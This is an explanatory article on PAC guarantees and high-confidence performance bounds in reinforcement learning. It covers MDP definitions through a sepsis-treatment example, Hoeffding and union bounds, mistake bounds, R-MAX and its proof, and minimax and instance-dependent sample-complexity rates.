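# Probably approximately correct guarantees in reinforcement learning and high-confidence bounds on a policy's performance

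## What is a policy's value, and what does a confidence statement about it mean?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The program learns a policy, written π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee is an upper limit on how much experience a learning algorithm needs before it behaves nearly optimally, with high probability. A high-confidence bound is a number that one particular policy's average performance is unlikely to be below.

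Someone about to deploy a policy usually wants the bound. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Steier (2025), argues, for example, that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, at a stated confidence, that it improves on the status quo. Both kinds of guarantee are claims about a policy's value, which has an exact definition.

### A treatment policy as a Markov decision process

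Theorists define value inside a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment that changes in response to decisions. For example, doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give. A review, *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, describes how Raghu and colleagues used intensive-care records to model this treatment problem as an MDP.

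The state is what the record contains about the patient when a decision is made: demographics, laboratory values, vital signs, and fluids in and out. Each action is a pair of doses, one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 actions. The reward is a number that follows an action. Raghu and colleagues placed it at the end and made it positive if the patient survived. The transitions are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the present state and action. They represent the patient's physiology, and nobody knows them. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. This is a fairly strong assumption for a patient, since a chart can omit something that happened yesterday and still matters.

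If each patient needs ten decisions, the horizon H is 10 and each patient's treatment is one episode. A trajectory is the full record of an episode's states, actions and rewards, and the return is the sum of those rewards. The value V^π is the expected return when the policy π makes the decisions. This expectation averages over which patient arrives, how the patient responds, and any randomness in π. If the return is 1 when the patient survives and 0 when the patient dies, the value is the probability that a patient survives under π.

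Other scoring scales can be converted to this one. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm to dynamically optimize mechanical ventilation in critical care* used +100 for survival and −100 for death. Adding 100 to those returns and dividing by 200 puts them in the range from 0 to 1, so a value of 0.80 corresponds to 60 on the original scale.

Many definitions of value also contain a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in the textbook draft *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a walk to a goal, where a reward of 1 that lies d steps ahead counts as γ^d now. If survival earns a reward of 1, then survival ten steps ahead counts as about 0.90 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.5 it counts as about 0.001, and a policy that optimises such a value will nearly ignore survival if anything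 else earns reward sooner. According to *ABC's of AI*, a guide for clinicians, a factor near 1 favours long-term outcomes such as mortality, and a factor near 0 favours short-term physiological improvement. More data cannot correct a bad choice of γ, because γ is part of how the policy's goal is defined. With a finite horizon one can leave discounting out, as the examples below do.

A policy's value is an average, so a bound on it doesn't show how outcomes vary between patients. A policy with value 0.80 might save four in five patients of every kind, or it might save everyone except one kind of patient that makes up a fifth of admissions.

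### What the 95% refers to

Suppose that a hospital can run π directly on n patients, and that nobody alters π in the meantime. Write V̂ for the average return of those n episodes. V̂ will miss V^π by luck, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the luck. For independent returns between 0 and 1 that share the mean V^π,

P(V̂ ≥ V^π + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

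V^π ≥ V̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The right-hand side is a lower confidence bound, and the square root is its half-width. It does not include the number of states, the number of actions or the horizon. Someone who can run the policy needs to know only the range of the returns and the number observed.

It is easy to go wrong about what is random here. Let the true value be 0.80, which nobody in the hospital knows. A first group of 600 patients has an average return of 0.81, and at 95% confidence the bound comes out at 0.76. Another 600 might have averaged 0.78, for a bound of 0.73. The data vary from group to group and the bound varies with them, while V^π stays at 0.80 throughout. The bound is wrong only if the group is so lucky that its average exceeds 0.85, and Hoeffding's inequality caps the probability of that at 5%. (For a survival rate of 0.80 the actual probability is nearer 0.1%. The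 inequality uses only the range of the returns and ignores how much they vary, so it is often this cautious.)

The 95% is therefore a property of the procedure. Once the evaluator has computed 0.76, nothing random remains, because the policy's value is either above 0.76 or not. The guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists as a common fallacy the belief that a particular published interval has a 95% chance of containing the truth. To state such a probability, the evaluator would need a prior distribution, which is a further assumption about which values were plausible before the data came in. Hoeffding's inequality does not require that assumption.

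The same formula has two uses, and much of the rest of the subject turns on the difference between them. One is planning. Before any data exist, the hospital fixes the half-width it can tolerate and solves for the number of episodes:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence this is 2.996 / 0.005, or about 600 episodes. Other choices give the following numbers.

| Half-width ε | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
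|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 231 | 346 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 922 | 1,382 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 23,026 | 34,539 |

Narrowing a confidence interval takes much more data than raising its confidence level. Cutting the permitted failure rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the data required by 2.3, whereas cutting the interval's half-width to a fifth multiplies it by 25.

The other use starts from data that the hospital already has. With 200 episodes and an average return of 0.80, the half-width at 95% confidence is 0.087, so the lower bound is 0.713. This bound is specific to this policy and these patients, whereas the 600 from the planning calculation holds for every policy and every MDP whose returns lie between 0 and 1, and was available before the first patient arrived. PAC theorems are, broadly, planning results, but a deployment decision needs a bound computed from data about the policy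 being considered.

Both uses require that the number of episodes not depend on the results. If a team keeps admitting patients until its bound passes 0.75, the bound has many chances to pass by luck instead of one, so the team can no longer claim 95% confidence.

Both also require running the policy, which is the main obstacle for a hospital, since 600 episodes would mean treating 600 patients under an untested rule. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to study when to start one vasopressor, vasopressin. Such records come from the doctors' policy rather than the one being evaluated, so an evaluator has to correct for the difference before averaging the outcomes. This is typically done with importance weights, which compare how probable the recorded actions are under the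 two policies.

### Many policies at once

If a hospital computes a separate 95% bound for each of 100 policies, up to five of the bounds can be wrong on average. Worse, the hospital is likely to choose a policy whose bound is wrong, because a bound that is too high makes its policy look good.

The standard correction is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. So the hospital sets the failure probability of each policy's bound to δ/100, and the chance that any of the hundred bounds is wrong is at most δ. For k policies, the half-width becomes √(ln(k/δ)/(2n)). Because k is inside a logarithm, the number of episodes needed per policy grows slowly with k. With k = 100 and a half-width of 0.05, each policy needs 1,521 episodes rather than 600. A team can also use the union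 bound to look at its results early. If it plans three looks and allows a failure probability of δ/3 for each, all three bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

That is still 1,521 episodes for each policy, or 152,100 in all. By contrast, 1,521 labelled images would be enough to evaluate a hundred image classifiers, because a label shows whether any classifier would have been right, even one that nobody has run yet. Windows on Theory's *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the notes of a lecture by the theorist Sham Kakade, identifies this reuse of data as the key to generalisation in supervised learning, which learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, data cannot always be reused this way.

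### From labelled examples to sequences of decisions

The PAC idea comes from supervised learning. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked when a program can learn a yes-or-no concept from examples in a feasible number of steps, and illustrated the achievable guarantee with an urn of marbles. The urn holds S types of marble in unknown proportions, and the learner wants a sample whose missing types make up at most 1% of the marbles in the urn. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws, with h = 100, are enough to succeed with probability above 99%. For ten types, that is about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions. The result is "approximately" correct because the learner may miss a few rare types, and only "probably" so because there is a small chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample.

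Valiant's definition of learnability has the same two allowances. For any distribution of examples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, find a rule that gives no false positives and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the true cases. Its running time must be polynomial in h, the size of the rule and the number of variables. Valiant used h to set both the failure probability and the error, but remarked that two parameters would be more precise, and later authors use two. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) gives the modern form, in which a PAC learner returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor whose error on a fresh example is within ε of the best in its class.

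Agarwal and colleagues point out that classification is a reinforcement learning problem with a horizon of 1. The input is the state, the predicted label is the action, and the reward is 1 for a correct prediction. Reinforcement learning becomes harder as the horizon grows.

The examples in Valiant's urn come from a distribution that the learner cannot affect. In reinforcement learning, as Kakade (2003) stresses in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, the learner is not given a training set, and what it finds out depends on what it does. If doctors never give high vasopressor doses to mildly ill patients, the records contain nothing about how such doses affect those patients, and records of another ten thousand patients under the same doctors will not help. To find out, someone has to try such a dose, perhaps with no reason to think it is good.

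Feedback is also delayed. A labelled image comes with its correct answer, but a death after ten doses does not show which dose was the mistake, or whether any was. Kakade calls such information "partially labeled" because the learner cares about long-term reward but observes only the immediate reward. In the sepsis problem, the learner observes no reward until the end, and ten choices among 25 actions make about 95 trillion possible sequences of doses. Li adds that the learner must allow for its own future errors when it chooses an action. For example, a dose that is right if good care follows may be wrong otherwise.

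Finally, the states that occur depend on the policy. If a new policy gives patients more fluid on the first day, they will be in a different condition on the second, and its later decisions may involve states that rarely appear in the earlier data. A classifier, by contrast, is normally used on the same kind of images it was trained on. Kakade treats the states that a good policy would visit as the counterpart of the test set in supervised learning, and notes that the learner may not know which states these are.

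## What does a PAC guarantee promise about a reinforcement learning algorithm?

A PAC guarantee gives a numerical limit on how long a reinforcement learning algorithm can take to succeed. For a long time, theorists could prove little more than that an algorithm would succeed eventually. Q-learning, for example, estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state, and its estimates converge to the correct values if it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Kearns and Singh (2002) pointed out in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that such results limit neither the number of actions nor the computing time.

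That number can limit either how often the algorithm acts badly over an unlimited run (a mistake bound) or how long it takes to stop and return a good policy (an output guarantee).

### Mistake bounds

Kakade proposed the mistake bound for a learner that follows one unbroken path of experience. Nobody returns it to a starting point, and there is no training period in which its performance doesn't count. At time t the environment is in state s_t, and the algorithm has some rule for choosing its present action and all later ones. Unlike an ordinary policy, this rule has a memory, because the algorithm goes on learning as it acts. Write V_t for the expected discounted reward of that rule from s_t onwards, and V*(s_t) for the most that any policy could achieve from there. Step t is a mistake if

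V_t < V*(s_t) − ε.

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, call an algorithm PAC-MDP if a polynomial limits the number of mistakes. Oh and Iyengar (2018), in *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, write out the quantifiers. For every ε > 0, every δ between 0 and 1, every MDP with S states, A actions and discount factor γ, and every starting state,

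P(number of mistakes ≤ B) ≥ 1 − δ,

where B is a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

The formula for B must hold for every MDP of a given size, including the hardest one. The probability is over the randomness of runs in a single environment. At δ = 0.05, the algorithm may therefore exceed B in up to one run in twenty at any given hospital, but this doesn't mean that it works in 95% of hospitals and fails in the rest. As Kakade stresses, B also doesn't grow with the length of the run.

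Whether ε is small depends on the scale of the values. This literature usually scales single rewards, rather than returns, to lie between 0 and 1, so the value can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, notes that in such a problem an ε of 20 or more gives no useful information, since every policy satisfies it.

Whether a step counts as a mistake depends on the policy, not on what happens next. Using a poor treatment rule is a mistake whether or not the patient survives, and using the best possible rule never is. Nobody sees the mistakes as they occur, because V_t and V*(s_t) are both unknown.

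Strehl and colleagues say that their definition doesn't limit when the algorithm acts badly, or how badly. B limits the number of mistakes, but it isn't a training time after which the algorithm is safe. Suppose that one patient in 10,000 arrives in an unusual condition, and that the algorithm must try each of 25 doses 100 times in that condition before it settles on one. It makes at most 2,500 mistakes there, but about 25 million patients will pass through the hospital before the last of them. Kawaguchi words the PAC-MDP condition as near-optimal behaviour from some time τ onwards, which is stronger than a mistake bound.

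### Output guarantees

An output guarantee is closer to Valiant's original idea, in which the learner gets its errors over with and then commits itself. For every ε and δ, and every MDP in the class, the algorithm stops after at most N(ε, δ) episodes and returns a policy π̂ such that

P(V^π̂ ≥ V* − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

N depends on the size of the problem too, and the probability again refers to the luck of the run that produced π̂.

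According to Strehl and colleagues, Fiechter (1994) was the first to prove that learning with a polynomial amount of experience is possible. Fiechter assumed that the learner has a reset, an action that returns it to a fixed starting state. A robot wandering through a building has no reset, though a hospital gets something like one with each admission. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an annotated list of results, sorts the literature by the learner's type of access: a single thread of experience, a thread with resets, or a generative model, which is a simulator that can be started from any state. As it points out, any result that holds for a single thread also holds for a generative model, so proofs without resets apply more widely.

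Kearns and Singh's algorithm, E3 (for "explicit explore or exploit"), works in any finite MDP without a reset, learning from a single continuous thread of experience. In the discounted case, it halts in some state and outputs a policy that is within ε of optimal from that state. Kearns and Singh explain that the guarantee can only cover this final policy because discounting gives early rewards the most weight, so good later behaviour can't make up for what they call "youthful mistakes", as it can when a learner is scored on its average reward over a long run.

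If all episodes start in the same way, each form of guarantee can be converted into a version of the other. An algorithm with an output guarantee can run for its N episodes and then use π̂ in every later episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, it makes at most N mistakes, counted in episodes. The reverse conversion takes more episodes. If at most 5,000 episodes are mistakes, we can run the algorithm for 100,000 and pick the policy from one of them at random. The chance of picking a mistake is at most 5%, plus at most δ for the chance that the bound fails. The choice is random because nobody can tell which episodes were mistakes.

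### How R-MAX learns

It isn't obvious that any algorithm could satisfy such a guarantee, since reaching anything new may take a long plan. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) introduced R-MAX, which is probably the simplest algorithm for which one can see why it works. In an MDP, it proceeds as follows.

1. For every pair of a state and an action, count the visits, and record the rewards and the states that followed. All counts start at zero.
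2. Call a pair "known" once its count reaches a threshold m. In the algorithm's model of the environment, a known pair has the average reward and the frequencies of next states that the algorithm observed.
3. In the same model, an unknown pair leads to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward at every step for ever. With discounting and rewards of at most 1, this makes an unknown pair worth 1/(1 − γ).
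4. Compute the best policy for this model and follow it until another pair becomes known. Then update the model and compute again.

R-MAX has no separate instruction to explore. It always takes the action its model rates best, and because the model overestimates untried actions, this often leads it to try something new. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. It had been used as a heuristic for years, and Brafman and Tennenholtz present their proof as its first formal justification. In the sepsis problem, R-MAX would plan as though any dose with fewer than m trials in a given state saved every patient. This makes learning efficient, but it also shows that a mistake bound provides little assurance of safety during learning.

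E3 uses the same division into known and unknown, but it chooses explicitly between exploring and exploiting. It explores if it finds an efficient way to reach something unknown, and otherwise follows the best policy in its learned model. Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted an algorithm that would also work in two-player games, where an opponent can block a plan to explore. R-MAX doesn't need to decide in advance whether to explore or exploit. If the opponent keeps it away from unknown pairs, it stays among known ones, where its model is accurate and its plan is therefore good.

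### Why the guarantee can be proved

The proof has three parts. It is easiest to follow over T steps, scored by their average reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose first that the model is exactly right about every known pair. Let p be the probability that the current plan reaches an unknown pair within the next T steps.

The model differs from reality only by being more generous. So the plan's value in the model is at least as high as the best value achievable in reality. The plan's real course and its imagined course are also identical until it meets an unknown pair, which happens with probability p, and the most it can lose in that event is 1. Hence

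real value of the plan ≥ best achievable value − p.

Given a small α, the plan is within α of optimal if p is below α. If p is α or more, the algorithm has at least an α chance of reaching an unknown pair and learning something. So it never gets stuck performing badly and learning nothing. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this the "implicit explore or exploit" lemma.

The model is never exactly right, and the simulation lemma bounds the resulting error. Kearns and Singh proved the original lemma. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved a slightly sharper version, which states that if every transition probability in the model is within ε/(NT) of the truth, where N is the number of states, then the model's estimate of every policy's T-step average reward is off by at most ε. They prove this by replacing the true transition probabilities with the model's, one step at a time. Each replacement can shift the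 probability of each of the N possible next states by up to ε/(NT), or ε/T in total, so T replacements add up to at most ε. With ten states, ten steps and ε = 0.1, each probability has to be accurate to 0.001.

The words "every policy" do a lot of work. R-MAX picks its plan after looking at the data, which is just the situation in which a separate bound for each policy would need a union bound over all of them. With 20 states and 25 actions there are 25^20 deterministic policies, or about 9 × 10^27. The simulation lemma makes it enough to estimate the 500 state-action pairs well, so Strehl and colleagues take their union bound over pairs instead. (Visits to a pair are not quite independent samples, because earlier outcomes affect whether the learner ever comes back. Strehl and colleagues note that the Markov property allows versions of the same inequalities that don't require independence.)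 If the model's error about any policy is at most e, the inequality above becomes

real value of the plan ≥ best achievable value − p − 2e,

since the error can enter once when the algorithm chooses its plan and once when the plan runs.

Each visit to an unknown pair raises its count by one, and the pair becomes known after m visits, so a run of any length has at most S × A × m such visits. Every stretch in which the plan is not near-optimal has a probability of at least α of including one. With 500 pairs, m = 100 and α = 0.1, there are at most 50,000 such visits and, on average, at most 500,000 bad stretches. A single run can exceed this average, so the proof treats the stretches as tosses of a biased coin. If a coin lands heads with probability α, then some constant times (k/α) ln(1/δ) tosses are enough to give k heads with probability 1 − δ. Setting k to S × A × m gives a finite B.

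The argument does not require every state-action pair to become known. R-MAX can leave whole regions unexplored forever if its plan is good without them.

Strehl and colleagues turn these steps into a general theorem. An algorithm has a mistake bound if its value estimates stay optimistic, if they are accurate for the pairs it counts as known, and if there is a limit on how often it can change its estimates or meet an unknown pair. An algorithm can meet all three conditions without building a model. Delayed Q-learning, for example, stores only one value for each pair. Each value starts at the maximum, 1/(1 − γ), and never goes below 0. The algorithm changes a value only when m new samples justify lowering it by at least a fixed amount, so each value can fall only a limited number of times. This limit takes the place of the limit on visits.

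The guarantee depends on m being large enough, and the values known to be sufficient are very large. For ten states, ten steps and ε = 0.1, Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula sets m at 64 billion. Later analyses show that far less experience is enough, and *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) gives upper and lower bounds that agree up to logarithmic factors. But *Success Probability of Exploration* (Zhang, Tang and Yao, 2016) reports that people who run R-MAX usually set m to about 10 or 20, whatever the size of the problem, and the theorem doesn't apply at those settings. Kawaguchi likewise objects that in published experiments, researchers have tuned algorithms with PAC proofs to the point where the proofs no longer cover them.

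The choice of ε also has a lasting effect on the algorithm. Once a state-action pair is known, the standard version of R-MAX ignores further data about it, so its policy can remain almost ε below optimal forever without this counting as a mistake. A stronger property, Uniform-PAC, covers all values of ε at once.

### What "polynomial" rules out

Requiring a polynomial bound rules out many approaches, though the requirement may look weak given numbers like these. One of them is the most common way of exploring, which is to act at random some of the time.

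*When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) uses a chain of n + 1 states to show how slow random exploration can be. At each state, one action moves the learner a step to the right and the other sends it back to the start. A learner that chooses at random reaches the far end only after n moves to the right in a row, which takes 2^(n+1) − 2 steps on average. That is 2,046 steps for n = 10 and about 2.3 quadrillion for n = 50, which would take about 71 years at a million steps a second.

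Suppose the only reward is at the far end of the chain. R-MAX heads for the nearest state-action pair it hasn't yet learned, which is never more than 51 steps away when n = 50. There are 102 pairs, and it must try each one m times to learn it, so it reaches the end within about 5,200 × m steps. With m = 20, which is plenty when moves are deterministic, this is roughly 104,000 steps.

Oh and Iyengar tested algorithms on a more forgiving chain, where a wrong move takes the agent back only one position and each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.2. The reward is 0.001 at the left end and 1 at the right end. They gave each algorithm 10,000 steps and averaged the total reward over 300 runs.

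| Algorithm | 10 states | 50 states |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with occasional random actions | 2,435 | 3 |
| Delayed Q-learning | 4,325 | 532 |
| Directed Delayed Q-learning (best setting) | 7,090 | 5,581 |

On the long chain, ordinary Q-learning earned a total of 3, which is what about 3,000 rewards at the left end would add up to, so it seems almost never to have found the right end. Oh and Iyengar's Directed Delayed Q-learning adds a bonus for actions that lead towards unfamiliar states. They prove a mistake bound for it of the same order as the one for Delayed Q-learning, yet it earned ten times as much as Delayed Q-learning on the 50-state chain. Two algorithms with the same guarantee can perform very differently in a particular environment, because the guarantee is a bound for the worst environment of that size.

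Random exploration can therefore still be a reasonable choice in some environments, even though it is not PAC-MDP. Liu and Brunskill prove that a period of random exploration is enough in many environments, such as those where, for every action that leads from one state to another, some action leads back with the same probability. Most grid mazes have this property, as does a simplified version of the video game Pong. Montezuma's Revenge, a game where simple exploration notoriously fails, resembles the chain because it returns the player to the start after each death. A PAC-MDP algorithm has to work in all of these environments without being told which one it is in.

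Requiring the bound to be polynomial in 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the horizon, excludes algorithms that need exponentially more experience as rewards move further into the future. Requiring it to be polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ limits how much more experience an algorithm can need to get closer to optimal or to succeed with higher probability. Strehl and colleagues call an algorithm "efficient PAC-MDP" only if its memory and computation per step are also polynomial.

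An algorithm whose need for experience grows only polynomially in S can still require too much, because S itself can be huge. A chart with 30 yes-or-no measurements has 2^30 possible states, or about a billion, and an algorithm that must visit each of them is useless. Strehl and colleagues mention several kinds of structure that can exponentially reduce the experience needed, such as when each measurement depends on only a few others. Those guarantees hold only for environments that have the structure.

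### Good behaviour only in the states that the learner visits

A mistake bound compares the algorithm with the best policy from its current state, not from a state it could have been in. If a robot drives off a ledge while exploring and can't get back up, and every policy earns nothing at the bottom, then every policy is optimal there and the robot makes no further mistakes. The fall itself adds only a few steps to the count of mistakes.

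Brafman and Tennenholtz discuss a similar case and argue that no algorithm could do better. A learner with no prior knowledge cannot know which action is right in its first state, and if a wrong action takes it away from that state permanently, it cannot return to try another. They consider their results useful mainly for environments where the learner can get from any state to any other.

Zhang and colleagues point out that even an algorithm with a polynomial mistake bound may need infinitely many steps to find a policy that is within ε of optimal in every state. For example, suppose that the first action R-MAX tries gives the maximum reward and leaves it in the same state. After m tries, repeating this action is worth 1/(1 − γ) in its model, the most that any unknown state-action pair can be worth. If R-MAX breaks ties in favour of known pairs, it repeats the action forever. It makes no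 mistakes for any ε, but it never learns what to do in other states. Kakade had already warned that the guarantee covers only the states that the algorithm happens to visit.

Zhang and colleagues therefore count a run as a success only if the final policy is near-optimal in every state. They also count every step taken to reach that policy, since a harmless step may use as many resources as a mistaken one. The every-state requirement is stricter than the usual output guarantees. Fiechter's guarantee concerns a fixed starting state, and Kearns and Singh's concerns the state where the algorithm halts. Whether the stricter standard is worth meeting depends on where the policy will be used. If a game always opens in the same position, the policy doesn't need to cover positions that good play never reaches.

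In a hospital, an output guarantee applies to the average over admissions, so a policy can satisfy it while failing a small group of patients. Suppose that the value is the survival rate, that ε = 0.05, and that one patient in a hundred has a rare complication. If a policy treats everyone else optimally but all the patients with the complication die, its value is at most 0.01 below the optimum, well within the 0.05 that the guarantee allows.

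## How much experience do PAC guarantees require?

Theorists have greatly reduced the experience that PAC guarantees require since Brafman and Tennenholtz's 64 billion visits per state-action pair. For environments small enough to list in a table, they know the best possible guarantee up to constant and logarithmic factors. They usually state it as a rate, a formula for how the sample complexity grows with the size of the problem.

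### The main rates

With single rewards between 0 and 1, a return can be as large as H, and ε is on that scale. If the transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next, the optimal rate for an output guarantee is

SAH³/ε² episodes.

For an environment with 16 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 20, with ε set to 1 (5% of the maximum return), the rate is 16 × 4 × 20³ = 512,000 episodes, before constants and logarithms. Evaluating one given policy to the same accuracy takes about 600 episodes.

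The formula is easier to understand as (S × A × H) × (H/ε)². The first factor is the number of combinations of state, action and step to learn about, here 1,280. The second is the number of episodes needed for each combination, here 400. This second factor comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to a return that ranges up to H, and it grows with the inverse square of ε.

Many papers report H² instead of H³ because they assume that transitions are the same at every step. The learner can then pool observations from different steps, so it has 64 transition distributions to learn rather than 1,280, and the rate falls to SAH²/ε², or 25,600 episodes. In *Beyond No Regret*, Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021) credit the H² rate to Dann and colleagues and the H³ rate to Ménard and colleagues. The two rates are consistent. If we make the step number part of the state, 16 states become 320,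 transitions no longer depend on the step, and the H² formula gives 512,000 episodes again.

In discounted problems, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon. Lattimore and Hutter prove in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* that an optimistic algorithm makes at most about

SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) × log(1/δ)

mistakes. This is a cube even though transitions are fixed, because it counts steps rather than episodes.

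| Setting | Rate | Example with H or 1/(1 − γ) = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes, transitions differ by step | SAH³/ε² episodes | 512,000 episodes (10.24 million steps) |
| Episodes, fixed transitions | SAH²/ε² episodes | 25,600 episodes (512,000 steps) |
| Discounted, fixed transitions | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) steps | 512,000 steps |

The best earlier bound for the discounted setting grew with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), and Lattimore and Hutter use a small example to show why fewer observations are enough. In the example, a machine earns 1 per step while it works, keeps working with probability p, and almost never recovers once it breaks. An error in estimating p can make the error in the machine's estimated value nearly 1/(1 − γ)² times as large. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the value to accuracy ε then takes about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) observations. But the error is magnified this much only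 when p is close to 1, and such a probability is easy to estimate because the outcomes hardly vary. Bernstein's inequality takes this low variance into account, which removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ).

Their proof assumes that each action has at most two possible next states, and without this restriction their bound has an extra factor of S. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) removes the restriction. Its bound has the same main term plus S²A/(ε(1 − γ)²). The added term is smaller than the main term when ε is below 1/(S(1 − γ)). In the example, this threshold is 1.25, just above ε = 1.

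### What the rates leave out

A rate shows how the required number of episodes scales. For example, doubling the horizon multiplies the H³ rate by eight if ε stays at 1, but only by two if ε stays at 5% of the maximum return. However, 512,000 is nearly useless as a forecast of the actual number of episodes.

*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) gives one of the few results with an explicit constant. Its learner has a simulator that it can start from any state. The learner draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimates the transitions, and computes the best policy for the estimated model. Zurek and Chen determine the sample complexity of this kind of sampling in the discounted setting up to a constant factor, including the logarithmic term. Their guarantee multiplies SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) by 37² × log(16SA/δ). For the example at 95% confidence, that multiplier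 is about 13,600, so the guarantee requires about 7 billion samples rather than 512,000.

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the first upper bound that matches SAH³/ε² for every ε in episodic learning without a simulator. Earlier bounds had the same main term plus another that is negligible only when ε is small. For the UCBVI algorithm, the additional term is S²AH³/ε. In the example, that is 8.2 million episodes, 16 times the main term. The newer bound lacks this term but has a logarithmic factor raised to the fifth power, which is in the millions in the example.

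They also point out that even a learner with a simulator would need a sample size of this order. In the worst case, then, having to explore requires little more experience than estimation alone.

### Why no algorithm can beat the rate

A minimax lower bound means that for any algorithm that satisfies the PAC guarantee, there is some environment of the given size in which it needs at least that much experience, though it may need far less in others. The bound depends on the PAC requirement, because a program that always returns "go left" needs no experience and is optimal in any environment where going left is always the best action.

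Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) proved the H³ lower bound in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* by constructing a hard environment. Here is a version with 24 states, 4 actions and 20 steps.

1. The learner starts in a waiting state and chooses one of six moments to leave it.
2. It then moves down a tree with four branches at each node, and its choices take it to one of 16 leaves.
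3. At the leaf it takes one of four actions. This sends it to a good state or a bad state, with probability one half each, and it stays there until the episode ends.
4. The good state pays 1 on each of the last 11 steps, whenever the learner arrived. Nothing else pays.

There may be one special combination of moment, leaf and action that reaches the good state with probability 0.645 instead of 0.5. For ε = 0.8, a policy is near-optimal only if it picks that combination more than half the time. Each episode tests exactly one of the 6 × 16 × 4 = 384 combinations. The task is like looking for one slightly biased coin among 384, when nothing the learner finds out about one coin helps with the others.

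In general, the number of coins is proportional to S × A × H and the bias is proportional to ε/H. Detecting a bias of that size takes on the order of (H/ε)² tosses per coin, so the total number of tosses is on the order of SAH³/ε². If transitions couldn't depend on the step, the moment of leaving would not matter and the total would have one fewer factor of H.

The proof considers what happens when no combination is special. An algorithm that stopped early would have tried some combination too few times to detect whether it was special, so it would fail in the environment where that combination is special. The proof's inequality implies that any PAC algorithm needs at least about 6,800 episodes on average in this example at 95% confidence. The rate without constants gives 1.2 million. The true requirement could be well below that, because upper and lower bounds with matching rates can still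 differ by a large constant factor.

### Environments that are easier than the worst case

Few environments are made of hundreds of nearly identical coins. If a bad dose is much worse than a good one, a few trials should be enough to rule it out. Instance-dependent results measure how much such large differences reduce the experience required.

The clearest case has deterministic transitions and random rewards, which Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022) studied in *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs*. Define the gap of a choice as the difference between the optimal value and the value of the best policy that makes that choice. Up to constants, any PAC algorithm must try each choice at least

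log(1/δ) / max(gap, ε)²

times. With ε = 1, a choice that costs 5 needs a twenty-fifth as many trials as one that costs 1 or less. The gap refers to the whole episode. If the learner can only reach a state by first making a serious mistake, every choice in that state has a large gap, and the learner needs to know very little about it. Their algorithm eliminates choices as soon as the data rule them out, and it matches the lower bound up to a factor of H² and logarithms.

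With random transitions, the amount of experience needed also depends on how hard a state is to reach. Wagenmaker and colleagues give an example that fits the rare complication at the end of the last section. Suppose that one patient in a hundred develops a complication under the better of two treatments, while every patient does under the worse one. An algorithm that tries to treat patients well as it learns will see the complication about once per hundred patients, so it takes about 100 times as long to learn how to manage it. Their algorithm, MOCA, would deliberately choose the worse treatment to see the complication sooner. They prove that no algorithm with low regret, meaning a small total loss of reward while learning, can match MOCA in such environments. MOCA's approach is a better way to explore in a simulator, but no hospital should allow it, so the slower rate applies there.

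However, Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann showed in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that one optimistic algorithm needs close to the minimum possible experience when transitions are deterministic.

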